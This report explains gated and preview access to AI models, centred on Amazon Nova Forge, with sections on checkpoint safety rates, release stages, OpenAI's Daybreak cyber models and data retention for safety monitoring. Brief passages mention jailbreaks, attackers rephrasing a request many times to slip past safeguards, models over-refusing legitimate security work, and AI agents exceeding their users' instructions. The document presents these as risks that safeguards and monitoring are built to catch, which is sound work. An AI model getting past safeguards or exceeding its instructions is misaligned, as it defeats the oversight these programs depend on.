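# Early access to preview AI models in Amazon Nova Forge and other customer programs

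## How AI models are built and released in stages

AI developers often let some customers use a new model before finishing it or releasing it to everyone. Such a model is called a preview model, and a preview open only to organizations the developer has approved is called a gated preview. Amazon did this in Nova Forge, a paid program in which companies train their own variants of Amazon's Nova models and get early access to new Nova models. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI ran gated previews of models with strong cybersecurity skills. OpenAI did so at the US government's request.

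Early access can mean that customers receive a model before the developer has finished training it. It can also mean that training is mostly complete but the developer still limits who may use the model.

### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is a very large network, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has learned only to continue whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers make the base model usable by training it on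 worked examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones (reinforcement learning). They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

Many developers now add a stage between pre-training and post-training, called mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and provisionally defines it as any intermediate phase that uses less data than pre-training and more than post-training, and that mixes general text with specialized material such as code, mathematics and sample instructions. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), developers aim to improve models' mathematics, coding and reasoning, and their ability to handle long documents.

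The public knows little about how most advanced models go through these stages. An exception is Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, published the data, code and intermediate results. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mid-training 100 billion, and a further stage for long documents 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning. For the larger model, the whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, with about 47 days spent producing the base model and about nine on post-training.

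During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run it or train it further. A checkpoint of Olmo 3 from day 40 would already contain most of the finished model's knowledge of the world, but it would not have gone through the nine days of post-training, when developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests.

### Why an early checkpoint may not refuse

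*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how those later steps affect safety. The researchers ran two standard safety tests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, on twelve checkpoints of the smaller Olmo 3 model and counted the unsafe answers. In the results below, "Instruct" is the version that answers directly, and "Think" is the version that first reasons at length.

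| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, finished | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, finished | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came with the first step of post-training. Preference optimization then made both versions less safe, and reinforcement learning lowered the rate of unsafe answers again on SORRY-Bench. On AILuminate, the finished Instruct model gave unsafe answers about twice as often as its earlier checkpoint. A later checkpoint is therefore not always safer, although the finished Instruct and Think models were far safer than the base model. The Allen Institute also trained variants from the base model using only reinforcement learning. The variant trained on a general mix of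 tasks gave unsafe answers more often than the base model on both tests, and the mathematics variant did so on AILuminate (39.2 percent against 35.4). These are small models from a single laboratory, and the exact figures will not carry over to a large commercial system.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which compared several model families stage by stage, found almost no refusals in base checkpoints and reliable refusals after instruction tuning. When a base model fails to give a harmful answer, its output is probably off topic. The 39 percent figure therefore does not mean that the base model refused the other 61 percent of requests.

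However, developers can do some safety training earlier. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) built safety reflection into pre-training. Before any fine-tuning, the success rate of one set of attacks against the base model fell from 9.89 percent to 2.92 percent, and to 1.01 percent with a variant of the method. An early checkpoint therefore may or may not have the finished product's refusals, so a customer who receives one has to ask which stages it has been through.

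Refusal training is only one of the safeguards in a finished product. Developers usually add others, such as filters that block harmful prompts and answers. These safeguards are separate from the model's weights, so a developer can also use them with an early checkpoint that it runs on its own servers. If a customer runs the weights elsewhere, the developer cannot be sure that these safeguards are in place.

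### Who can use a model, and whether the developer can take it back

Release has its own sequence, which runs roughly as follows.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Yes, at once |
| Outside testing | Researchers and specialist testers whom the developer invites | Yes, if the developer hosts the model; if a tester holds the weights, only a contract protects them |
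| Gated preview | Organizations the developer has approved | Yes, by closing their access |
| Public preview | Any customer who accepts the preview terms | Yes, with a few weeks' notice or none |
| General availability | Any eligible customer, under standard terms and support | Yes, but normally on a published schedule |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | No |

Few models pass through all six stages. Many commercial models stop at general availability, and their developers never publish the weights. Mistral, a French developer, put its Mistral Large 4 into public preview on October 6, 2026 and announced that open weights would follow. The Allen Institute published the weights of Olmo 3 outright, including early checkpoints. There is also no agreement on which stage first counts as deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the word even to a developer's internal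 use, while laws and company policies may use a different starting point.

A developer can withdraw a model as long as the weights stay on its own servers. Customers send in requests and get back answers, and the developer can cut off their access at any time. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, users can remove safeguards more easily, and no one can monitor what users do. Weights can also become public before the developer intends. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began.

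### What "unfinished" means to a customer

Microsoft resells models from many developers and publishes definitions of the four labels it gives them in its online services. "Experimental" models are for early trials and may have significant limitations. "Preview" models are early versions that may evolve into generally available ones. "Generally available" models are ready for production, meaning live work that a business relies on. The "default" model is the standard choice for most situations. Microsoft warns that experimental and preview models may change often, vary in quality or go offline, and that it may update or remove them without notice. It tells customers to use them only for testing and evaluation.

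On Foundry, its platform for software developers, Microsoft typically guarantees a preview model for about 90 days from launch. The model's weights may change in that time, and Microsoft does not promise that it will ever become generally available. When the preview ends, Microsoft moves customers to a newer preview or to the finished model, or in rare cases shuts the model down without a replacement. Customers get at least 30 days' notice and cannot choose to stay on the old version. Once a model is generally available, its weights are fixed. Microsoft normally keeps it open to new customers for 12 months and retires it after 18, though it may do so sooner because of a security or compliance problem.

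When a preview model is retired, its replacement may be the finished version or a different model. In July 2025 Microsoft retired two OpenAI previews. It directed users of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, to the finished o1, but for gpt-4.5-preview it suggested gpt-4.1, a different model. A company that had built a product on GPT-4.5 had to retest it on a model it had not originally chosen.

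Other companies use the same words differently. Google permits production use of its preview Gemini models and gives at least two weeks' notice before retiring them. It warns against production use for its experimental models. Even within one catalog, a model's label can depend on who supplies it. In mid-2026, Microsoft listed gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as generally available when Microsoft sold it directly and as a preview when its partner Fireworks supplied it.

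The labels also don't show how safe a model is. Microsoft offered a version of Grok-4.1 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, as experimental after its own evaluations had found the model "less aligned" than others, with lower scores on tests of safety and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its refusal training). Microsoft gave the same advice against production use as for every other experimental model, and told customers about the safety results only in a separate warning.

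### Three reasons for a preview

Companies release some previews to collect product feedback. Google gives this as the purpose of its experimental models, and Microsoft describes its preview features similarly. Customers try tasks that the developer's staff would not think of, and they report problems while the product is still easy to change.

Early access can also give customers a commercial advantage, because those who start early can have a product ready when competitors are only beginning. Microsoft's *Available now* announced OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as an experimental model in Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI assistants, alongside OpenAI's own release. Microsoft had not yet completed its evaluations, but customers could "stay ahead of the curve" by testing the model on their own work in the meantime.

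The third reason is to reduce risk. A developer that is unsure how much harm a model could do, or how well its safeguards will work, can limit access to a few users it knows while it continues testing.

These aims call for different customers. A large and varied group gives the most useful feedback, while a head start is worth more when fewer competitors share it. To reduce risk, a developer needs time and users it can vet and monitor. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. The word "preview" alone is therefore weak evidence of caution, because a developer that wants feedback or wants to please a large customer may do no extra safety testing.

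In practice, companies use previews both to limit risk and to test the product. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced on June 26 that a small group of trusted partners would get the GPT-5.6 models first, with general availability planned within weeks. The main reason was risk. OpenAI judged that Sol, the strongest of the models, stayed below the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, but conceded that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It therefore added several safeguards: trained refusals, automatic checks that can pause an answer while a second model reviews it, and reviews of suspicious accounts. The preview was also a product test. Such safeguards sometimes block legitimate security work, and OpenAI wanted to learn from its partners whether they could still do their normal jobs.

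### From GPT-2 to the gated previews of 2026

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company held back the larger versions because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or mass-produce abusive posts. OpenAI at first published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (roughly, the model's weights). MIT Technology Review reported that year that some researchers thought this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, while four outside research groups studied the models, including the unreleased full-size one. Withholding the full model could work for only a limited time, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five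 groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November OpenAI released the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and people in a Cornell University survey had rated the full model's text barely more credible than that of the 774-million version (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), though another partner had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. Two years later *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing it after an unflattering finding. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages by size, and it could not withdraw the weights once they were published. The gated previews of 2026 instead keep the weights on company servers and give access to more users over time. They included GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos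 Preview, which Microsoft listed in its catalog as a "gated research preview".

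## What Nova Forge customers receive early

Amazon launched Nova Forge on December 2, 2025 at re:Invent, the annual conference of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Forge was generally available from that day, but two of the new models that came with it, Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni, were previews. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) offered subscribers both "early Nova checkpoints" and "early access to new Nova models". Only the second benefit involves a model before its general release.

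At the launch, Amazon argued that companies with valuable data of their own had three poor options. They could fine-tune a finished commercial model, which changes it only superficially. They could continue training an open-weight model without its original training data, and risk damaging basic skills such as following instructions. Or they could build a model from scratch at enormous expense. Forge lets a company start with a partly trained Amazon model and add its own data to the rest of the training. Amazon calls the resulting custom model a "Novella".

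### From subscription to a working Novella

A company requests a subscription through SageMaker AI, AWS's service for training models. Once the Nova team approves the request by email, the company adds a tag to its account settings to unlock the Forge features, according to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*. AWS told CNBC that the service costs $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025). The fee does not cover help from Amazon's engineers, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio, and AWS may charge separately for the computers used for training. Ordinary fine-tuning of Nova models does not require a Forge subscription.

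The subscriber then chooses a checkpoint. Karan Bhandarkar, a product manager at AWS, said in a conference session that Forge offers one from the end of each main stage of training, and that the right one depends on the company's data. Kazuya published a machine-generated transcript of the session in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

| What the company has | Where it should start |
|---|---|
| A very large amount of unstructured material, such as documents | Pre-trained checkpoint |
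| A moderate amount of unstructured material, such as examples of step-by-step reasoning | Mid-trained checkpoint |
| A large set of questions paired with good answers | Mid-trained checkpoint |
| A smaller set of such pairs, or a way to score answers | Post-trained checkpoint |

The learning rate, which sets how much each batch of data changes the model's weights, is the reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Developers keep this rate high for most of pre-training, then lower it toward the end while showing the model their most valuable data, a step called annealing. Bhandarkar argued that open-weight base models usually come from after this step, when new material has less effect, while Forge's pre-trained checkpoint comes from before it. Olmo 3 is an exception among open-weight models because its early checkpoints are published.

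Next, the subscriber mixes its own data with data that Amazon selected for training Nova. This is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while learning new material. Amazon supplies configuration files, called recipes, with suggested proportions. Its main evidence comes from an AI team in its own retail business. The team trained a new model from the pre-trained checkpoint, and it scored about 10 percent higher than the team's existing model on a language test about shopping. Bhandarkar said that the new model also improved on the general version of the test, but gave no figure. The team evidently avoided serious forgetting, but nobody can tell how much the mixing contributed without a comparison run that left out Amazon's data.

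Reinforcement fine-tuning, an optional further step, needs a reward function to score each of the model's attempts at a task. Customers of such services usually upload their scoring code to the provider, which is impractical for a drug company whose scores come from chemistry software in its own laboratory. Forge can instead send the model's output to the customer's software and get a score back. For tasks with many steps, the customer's software can also direct the whole sequence and score it at the end. Cosine AI, a London startup that makes coding agents, helped Amazon design this feature so that Cosine could train a model with the same tools its product uses.

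When training ends, the customer imports the Novella into Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, where only that customer can use it. AWS later added SageMaker as a second place to run Novellas, according to *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models*. The checkpoints stay in storage that AWS manages, according to *Amazon Nova customization on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, so customers with early access do not receive a file of weights. Customers train and run their Novellas on Amazon's systems, so Amazon can still monitor them or cut off access.

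### The first customers

Amazon named seven organizations that were already building models with Forge: Booking.com, Cosine AI, Nimbus Therapeutics, Nomura Research Institute, OpenBabylon, Reddit and Sony. Amazon's own store and Alexa teams also used it.

The customers entered training at different points. To build a model specialized in Japanese finance, Nomura Research Institute continued pre-training on a mix of its own and Amazon's data and then carried out the later stages. Sony used reinforcement learning for a legal research assistant. Nimbus, a small drug developer, combined supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning on Nova 2 Lite, the smaller and cheaper of the new reasoning models. It reported that its model beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by 20 to 50 percent at predicting molecular properties. GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker that joined later, said its customized Nova 2 Lite beat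 Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percentage points at writing new code for its specialized software.

These results come from customers Amazon chose to feature, and they measure the narrow tasks each company trained its model to do. They are reasonable evidence that a small model with the right data can beat a larger general one at a specialized job. They provide little information about how often Forge projects fail.

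### Two meanings of "early"

Nova 2 Lite was generally available on the day Forge launched, so subscribers who trained its pre-trained checkpoint were working with an early stage of a model Amazon had already released. Subscribers could also use Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni, which were not yet generally available. Pro was the most capable Nova model for complex work such as software engineering. It accepted text, images, video and speech, and answered in text. Omni accepted the same inputs and could also generate images.

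Amazon's announcement blurred the distinction. The company said customers could start building Novellas with Nova 2 Lite "today", and early access to Pro and Omni would give them a "head start" in building applications "and their Novellas" with more capable models. A reader could easily conclude that subscribers would soon be able to train Pro and Omni too.

However, subscribers had no documented way to train the preview models, Pro and Omni, in the eight months after launch, although Amazon may have made private arrangements with particular customers. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Nova recipes* listed only one second-generation model for customization, Nova 2 Lite. In July, AWS had listed Nova 2 Lite and four older Nova models as open to fine-tuning on Bedrock, but neither preview model. AWS's *Nova Forge SDK*, which describes a programming toolkit for Forge, says that "All Nova Models"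 support continued pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, but those words link to the recipes page, where the only Nova 2 model is Lite. The toolkit restricts reinforcement fine-tuning to Lite by name.

Subscribers may have been able to use Pro to train other models without changing Pro itself. Amazon promoted Pro as a "teacher" for distillation, in which a large model writes examples and a smaller model learns from them. A subscriber could in principle have had Pro write worked answers and then trained Nova 2 Lite on them. Amazon listed distillation among Forge's features but did not specify whether it worked with Pro during the preview.

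AWS also did not make clear who outside Forge could get the previews. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) offered Pro to all Forge customers, then told anyone interested to contact their AWS account team. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Omni in Preview* (2025) used almost the same words for Omni. The instruction could mean that any AWS customer could ask for access, or that subscribers had to ask before Amazon switched on theirs. AWS promised access only to subscribers and gave no criteria for anyone else.

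Rohit Prasad, then Amazon's head scientist for artificial general intelligence, told CNBC that Forge subscribers would get Pro. CNBC added that they could try it at the same time as Amazon's engineers. Amazon presented the early access as a commercial benefit, not a way to limit risk while it tested the models.

### How Reddit used the program

Reddit's case is the best documented because Rosa Català, an engineer there, described it at the AWS session. Reddit moderates many communities with different rules and slang. Its existing models learned from past posts, so they tended to miss new kinds of abuse. When a new threat appeared, Reddit had to gather examples, train a model and deploy it, which could take days or weeks. Català estimated that giving every community its own model would require more than 100,000 models.

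Reddit was in Forge's beta, so it had access before the service went on sale. It first built a test from records of how its moderators and safety teams had handled real posts, then ran supervised fine-tuning, teaching the model simple cases before harder ones. The model also produced an uncertainty estimate for each post, so that Reddit could send the most doubtful ones to human reviewers.

Català reported that this stage replaced several separate systems and raised precision (the share of flagged posts that break the rules) by 26 percentage points. Recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches) rose by "16 percent". She did not explain whether this meant 16 percentage points or a relative increase. For example, a recall of 50 percent would rise to 66 percent in the first case and 58 percent in the second.

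Reddit then went back to a pre-trained checkpoint and mixed its own data with Amazon's. Much of Reddit's data had no formal labels, but it recorded how users and moderators reacted to posts. Català reported 25 percent fewer missed threats, but she didn't give the actual miss rates or say which system she was comparing against. Reddit planned to combine this model with the fine-tuning from the first stage and then add reinforcement learning.

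Català did not name the Nova model that Reddit trained, or say how much data Reddit used or in what proportions. She also did not mention using Pro or Omni. All the benefits she described came from training on checkpoints. Her account therefore shows how Forge's customization worked for Reddit, but offers no evidence about the value of Forge's preview models.

### What became of the previews

eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) summarized a Business Insider report from July 28, 2026, less than eight months after the launch, that Amazon was winding down much of the Nova line. Employees said Nova 2 Omni, the older high-end model Nova Premier, the image generator Canvas and the video generator Reel were in "keep the lights on" mode, meaning that Amazon would maintain them but invest less in improving them. Forge would continue, along with Nova 2 Lite,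 the speech model Nova 2 Sonic and Nova Act, a service for automating work in web browsers. Amazon was moving resources to a new model from its Frontier Model Research team.

*Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) described all four products as being deprecated, but AWS had scheduled shutdowns for only three of them: Premier on September 14, and Canvas and Reel on September 30. It had announced no end date for Omni. eWEEK did not list Nova 2 Pro among the products losing investment or among those that would continue.

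Amazon's public material from the following months suggests that both previews stalled. Amazon updated its guide to the Nova models on October 22, but left out Nova 2 Pro and Omni and called "Nova Pro" its most capable multimodal model. The guide uses the full name "Nova 2 Lite", so "Nova Pro" evidently means the first-generation model from 2024. AWS also published advice on moving from the first generation to the second, reposted in HKU SPACE's *Migrate from Amazon Nova 1 to Amazon Nova 2 on Amazon Bedrock*. In it, AWS directs customers to Nova 2 Lite as the generally available option, and advises those leaving the larger Pro and Premier models to test Lite with extended reasoning turned on. These omissions do not prove that Amazon shut off access, because a guide for general customers might leave out a gated preview that still exists. But as of early December 2026, there is no sign that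 either model has reached general availability.

Nova Forge is still available and is now part of a broader offering. In December 2026, AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* advertised customization of Amazon Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on December 1, and of other developers' open-weight models, including Gemma, Nemotron and Qwen. The Forge team writes the recipes for these models. Under the Nova Forge name, AWS still offers Nova checkpoints from every stage of training and the option to mix in Amazon's data, but it does not mention Nova 2 Pro or Omni in describing this offer.

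### What a stalled preview means for a customer

A company that trained a Novella from Nova 2 Lite lost little, because Amazon continued to develop that model. According to AWS's *Nova 2 Lite*, the model will reach its end of life no earlier than December 2, 2026, and only after a "Legacy" period of at least six months. That date has passed, but AWS has not set an end date.

A company that built a product on Omni is worse off. The product may keep working, but the company cannot expect many improvements and has no finished version to move to. It would also struggle to replace Omni within the Nova family. Amazon had promoted Omni as a way to avoid connecting several specialized models, and a customer leaving it would probably have to connect them. Nova 2 Lite can read images and video but cannot generate images. Canvas could, but AWS scheduled it to shut down in September, and Amazon's October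 guide lists no image generator. The customer would need another developer's model to generate images, and would have to rewrite prompts and repeat its tests of quality, cost and security.

The practical substitutes for Nova 2 Pro are Nova 2 Lite, the older Nova Pro or a competitor's model on Bedrock. If a company had used Nova 2 Pro as a teacher to train a smaller model, the smaller model would keep working after Nova 2 Pro became unavailable, but the company would need a different teacher for the next round of training.

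## How companies choose early customers and what terms they set

Amazon gave early access to Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni mainly to customers who bought a subscription. Other developers start with existing customers, organizations that do protective work such as cyber defense, or users they have vetted. Many programs combine these methods because each one screens for something different.

### Payment, relationships, purpose and vetting

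Charging a fee is the easiest selection method to run. A company that pays Forge's six-figure annual fee probably has a serious project and staff to work on it. Payment doesn't show that the company is trustworthy, though, since careless or malicious buyers can pay too. A high price also keeps out universities and small firms that might have found different problems.

A developer that gives early access to existing customers already knows how they work. These customers can test the model on real tasks and compare the results with those from older models, so they can give useful feedback within days. But the developer learns less about how people who aren't yet customers will use the model. Existing customers may also soften their criticism because they want early access to the next model.

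Some developers choose defenders as early customers so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool. Anthropic chose the first organizations for Claude Mythos Preview largely on this basis. This method favors customers whose work benefits others, but a developer can't easily verify an applicant's intent. When AWS (2026) began offering OpenAI's security models, it noted that a request to reproduce a software flaw looks the same whatever the user's intent.

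Vetting means checking who users are, how well they protect their accounts, and whether they have permission to test the systems they name. It is the only method that examines trustworthiness directly, but it describes a customer on the day of approval. An employee may misuse the account later, or a thief may steal the login. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reported that some of the attempted misuse the company had seen involved stolen credentials from business customers. Vetting also doesn't stop a model from exceeding an honest user's instructions.

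### What customers tested in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave a small group of customers a pre-production version of Claude Opus 4.6 days before its public launch. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) follows four of them: Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers; bolt.new and Lovable, whose products build software from written instructions; and the online-store company Shopify.

Harvey had experienced lawyers try the model and ran it on BigLaw Bench, its own test of legal work. Opus 4.6 scored 90.2 percent, with perfect marks on 40 percent of the tasks, and was the first Anthropic model to pass 90 percent. At bolt.new, staff kept their first impressions to themselves to avoid biasing each other. One developer there had a bug that the previous model had failed at least five times to fix. Opus 4.6 found the cause on its first try. The program was sending eight searches to an outside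 service at once, and other queries were bypassing the code meant to limit their rate.

A Shopify engineer asked Opus 4.6 to translate a large code library from one programming language to another. The model converted almost all of it in one attempt, checking its work against the original tests. Lovable ran benchmarks, and the company's engineers built apps to try the model out. Lovable's engineering lead also returned to a subway-mapping project that earlier models had failed to complete, and Opus 4.6 got further than they had.

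Anthropic published this account to promote the model. The company wrote that customers' candid criticism shapes the version it ships and that not all of the feedback was positive, but it gave no example of a fault customers found or a change it made. One Shopify engineer said he had no substantial feedback. A few days is also probably too short for much retraining. Customers mainly wanted to know whether the model was good enough for their own products, and none of the tests Anthropic described measured whether the model could help someone cause harm.

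### Vetted access for security work

Many security professionals have found that advanced models refuse too many of their legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI relaxes its safeguards for approved users through its Daybreak program. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* introduced two levels of access.

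Daybreak Blue gave approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate filters that screen cybersecurity requests, though the model still refused some requests because of its training. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI had trained further to find software flaws, write code that exploits them, and refuse less often.

OpenAI measured how often each model complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits.

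| Model and access | Requests it complied with |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier security model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on these requests, so it is useful for more routine defensive work instead. Red removed nearly all of the refusals, so OpenAI depends much more on vetting and monitoring to prevent misuse by Red customers. OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and from misalignment, in which a model acts against its user's intentions.

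Before launching GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI gave it to a group of "trusted customer partners". One of them, the security company SpecterOps, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved in weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose which testimonials to publish, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6.

Applicants may have to describe their organization, its security skills and their planned work. OpenAI weighs their identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but only businesses can apply for Red. Customers may use Daybreak only for internal work on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell it or build it into a product. Since September 1, OpenAI has required individual users to have hardware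 security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful.

OpenAI has tightened these rules for its newer models. A Blue customer gets fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol, but needs Red to get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval on top of Red, and OpenAI must first verify the customer's security setup.

Both levels became available on Amazon Bedrock on August 11. Customers must enroll with OpenAI even if they plan to use the models only through AWS (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). Once OpenAI approves them, they ask their AWS account team to turn on access. Amazon (2026) said its security teams were already using both models.

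### What AWS preview customers agree to

AWS's Service Terms include rules for betas, previews and any other AWS service that is not yet generally available. These rules would cover Nova 2 Pro and Omni unless a subscriber negotiated different terms. These were the main rules in the May 11, 2026 version.

| Subject | Rule for previews |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Evaluation, without sensitive data, unless AWS tells the customer otherwise |
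| Changes | AWS may change features, usage limits and terms at any time |
| Reliability | No service level agreement, the usual promise about uptime |
| Test results | AWS owns what customers report to it; customers may use their findings only for internal evaluation |
| Confidentiality | Covers test results, suggestions and even the preview's existence |
| Ending access | AWS may suspend or end access at any time; access ends automatically when the finished version comes out |
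| Customer's content | AWS may delete it and may not transfer it to the finished version |
| Liability | No more than the customer paid for the preview in the previous 12 months |

These terms fit poorly with how Amazon sold early access. It promised Forge subscribers a "head start" in building applications, but the standard terms let them use a preview only for evaluation. A subscriber could build a prototype and learn what the model did well, but running a live business on it would have been risky because AWS could change or withdraw the model without warning. AWS's liability would also be capped at zero if it charged nothing for the preview.

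AWS normally lets customers publish benchmarks of its services if they include enough detail for others to repeat the test and let AWS test their products in return. Its confidentiality rule for previews is stricter. A subscriber who found a serious weakness in Nova 2 Pro would have needed permission to warn other customers, even though AWS had announced the model publicly. The public therefore learns about most previews from the developer and the customers it chooses to quote.

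Customers get much more protection after general availability. In a May 2026 AWS Customer Agreement reproduced by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, AWS promises at least 12 months' notice before discontinuing a material function of a generally available service. AWS can retire individual models on shorter notice, as with Nova 2 Lite, but customers still get months to move. A preview customer could lose access on the day the finished model is released, so it should prepare to switch before then.

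### Safety monitoring against customer privacy

Businesses that handle sensitive information often want zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither their prompts nor the model's answers. Developers have a safety reason to keep both. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a harmful request, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Each request may look ordinary alone, so the attack becomes visible only when someone compares them.

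Anthropic applied this reasoning to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it launched on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic designated both as "Covered Models", its term for models whose capabilities call for additional safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default data retention period of at least 30 days, after which the company deletes the data unless there is a safety investigation or a legal reason to keep it. The rule depends on a model's capabilities, so it still applies once the model is generally available.

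AWS had previously kept Bedrock customers' data away from the companies that made the models. But to use Fable 5, customers had to agree that Anthropic could receive their prompts and outputs, keep them for 30 days and have people review them. AWS warned that the data would leave its "security boundary".

Chris Farris, a researcher at the security firm Securosis, objected in *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* that Bedrock's value lay in its neutral position between customers and model developers. He wrote that without this neutrality Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, but with fewer features". He added that companies would have to revise privacy contracts and consider whether US authorities could demand their data from Anthropic. He also criticized AWS for giving no warning, since a single command could change the setting for a whole account before its security team knew the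 option existed.

AWS said the data would leave its boundary, while Anthropic said data retained through Bedrock would stay in AWS. Farris suggested both could be true if Anthropic's systems and reviewers read the data where AWS stored it, but customers had no clear written answer.

InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quoted other objections from Reddit users. One in Germany called the rule a "deal breaker". Another had a contract that allowed AWS to handle health data, but no such contract with Anthropic. A few comments cannot show how common these problems were, but large companies had similar concerns. Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026).

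Anthropic at first defended the rule. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, but predicted that it would be unpopular and could hurt Anthropic's business, especially if competitors did not do the same.

On August 19, 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's conversations while the content stays on systems the customer controls. OpenAI says it learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The Next Web noted in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* that outsiders could not check this claim until OpenAI published the technical details.

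On September 1, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It said that more than 100 customers had helped to design it, and that many of them understood the safety case for retention but could not easily accept it under their industries' rules. The system works in three steps:

1. The customer stores its prompts and the model's answers in its own cloud account, and can encrypt them with its own keys.
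2. Automated systems search recent activity for signs of serious misuse, stolen credentials or AI agents exceeding their instructions.
3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team then investigates using its own records.

The monitoring system entered public beta in November. Anthropic does not charge for it, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage. On Bedrock, AWS operates the monitoring and the data stays within AWS, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

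AWS has also changed the standard arrangement for customers outside the program. AWS's *Data retention* states that the company no longer shares Bedrock content with model developers, and that its own staff carry out any human review Anthropic requires. The rules now depend on the model, and a customer who wants Fable must still turn on retention, or Bedrock will block the customer's requests.

| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps for safety monitoring | Human review |
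|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | None |
| OpenAI's commercial models, including Daybreak | Only content that automatic filters flag, for up to 30 days | None; automated analysis only |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Possible, by AWS staff |

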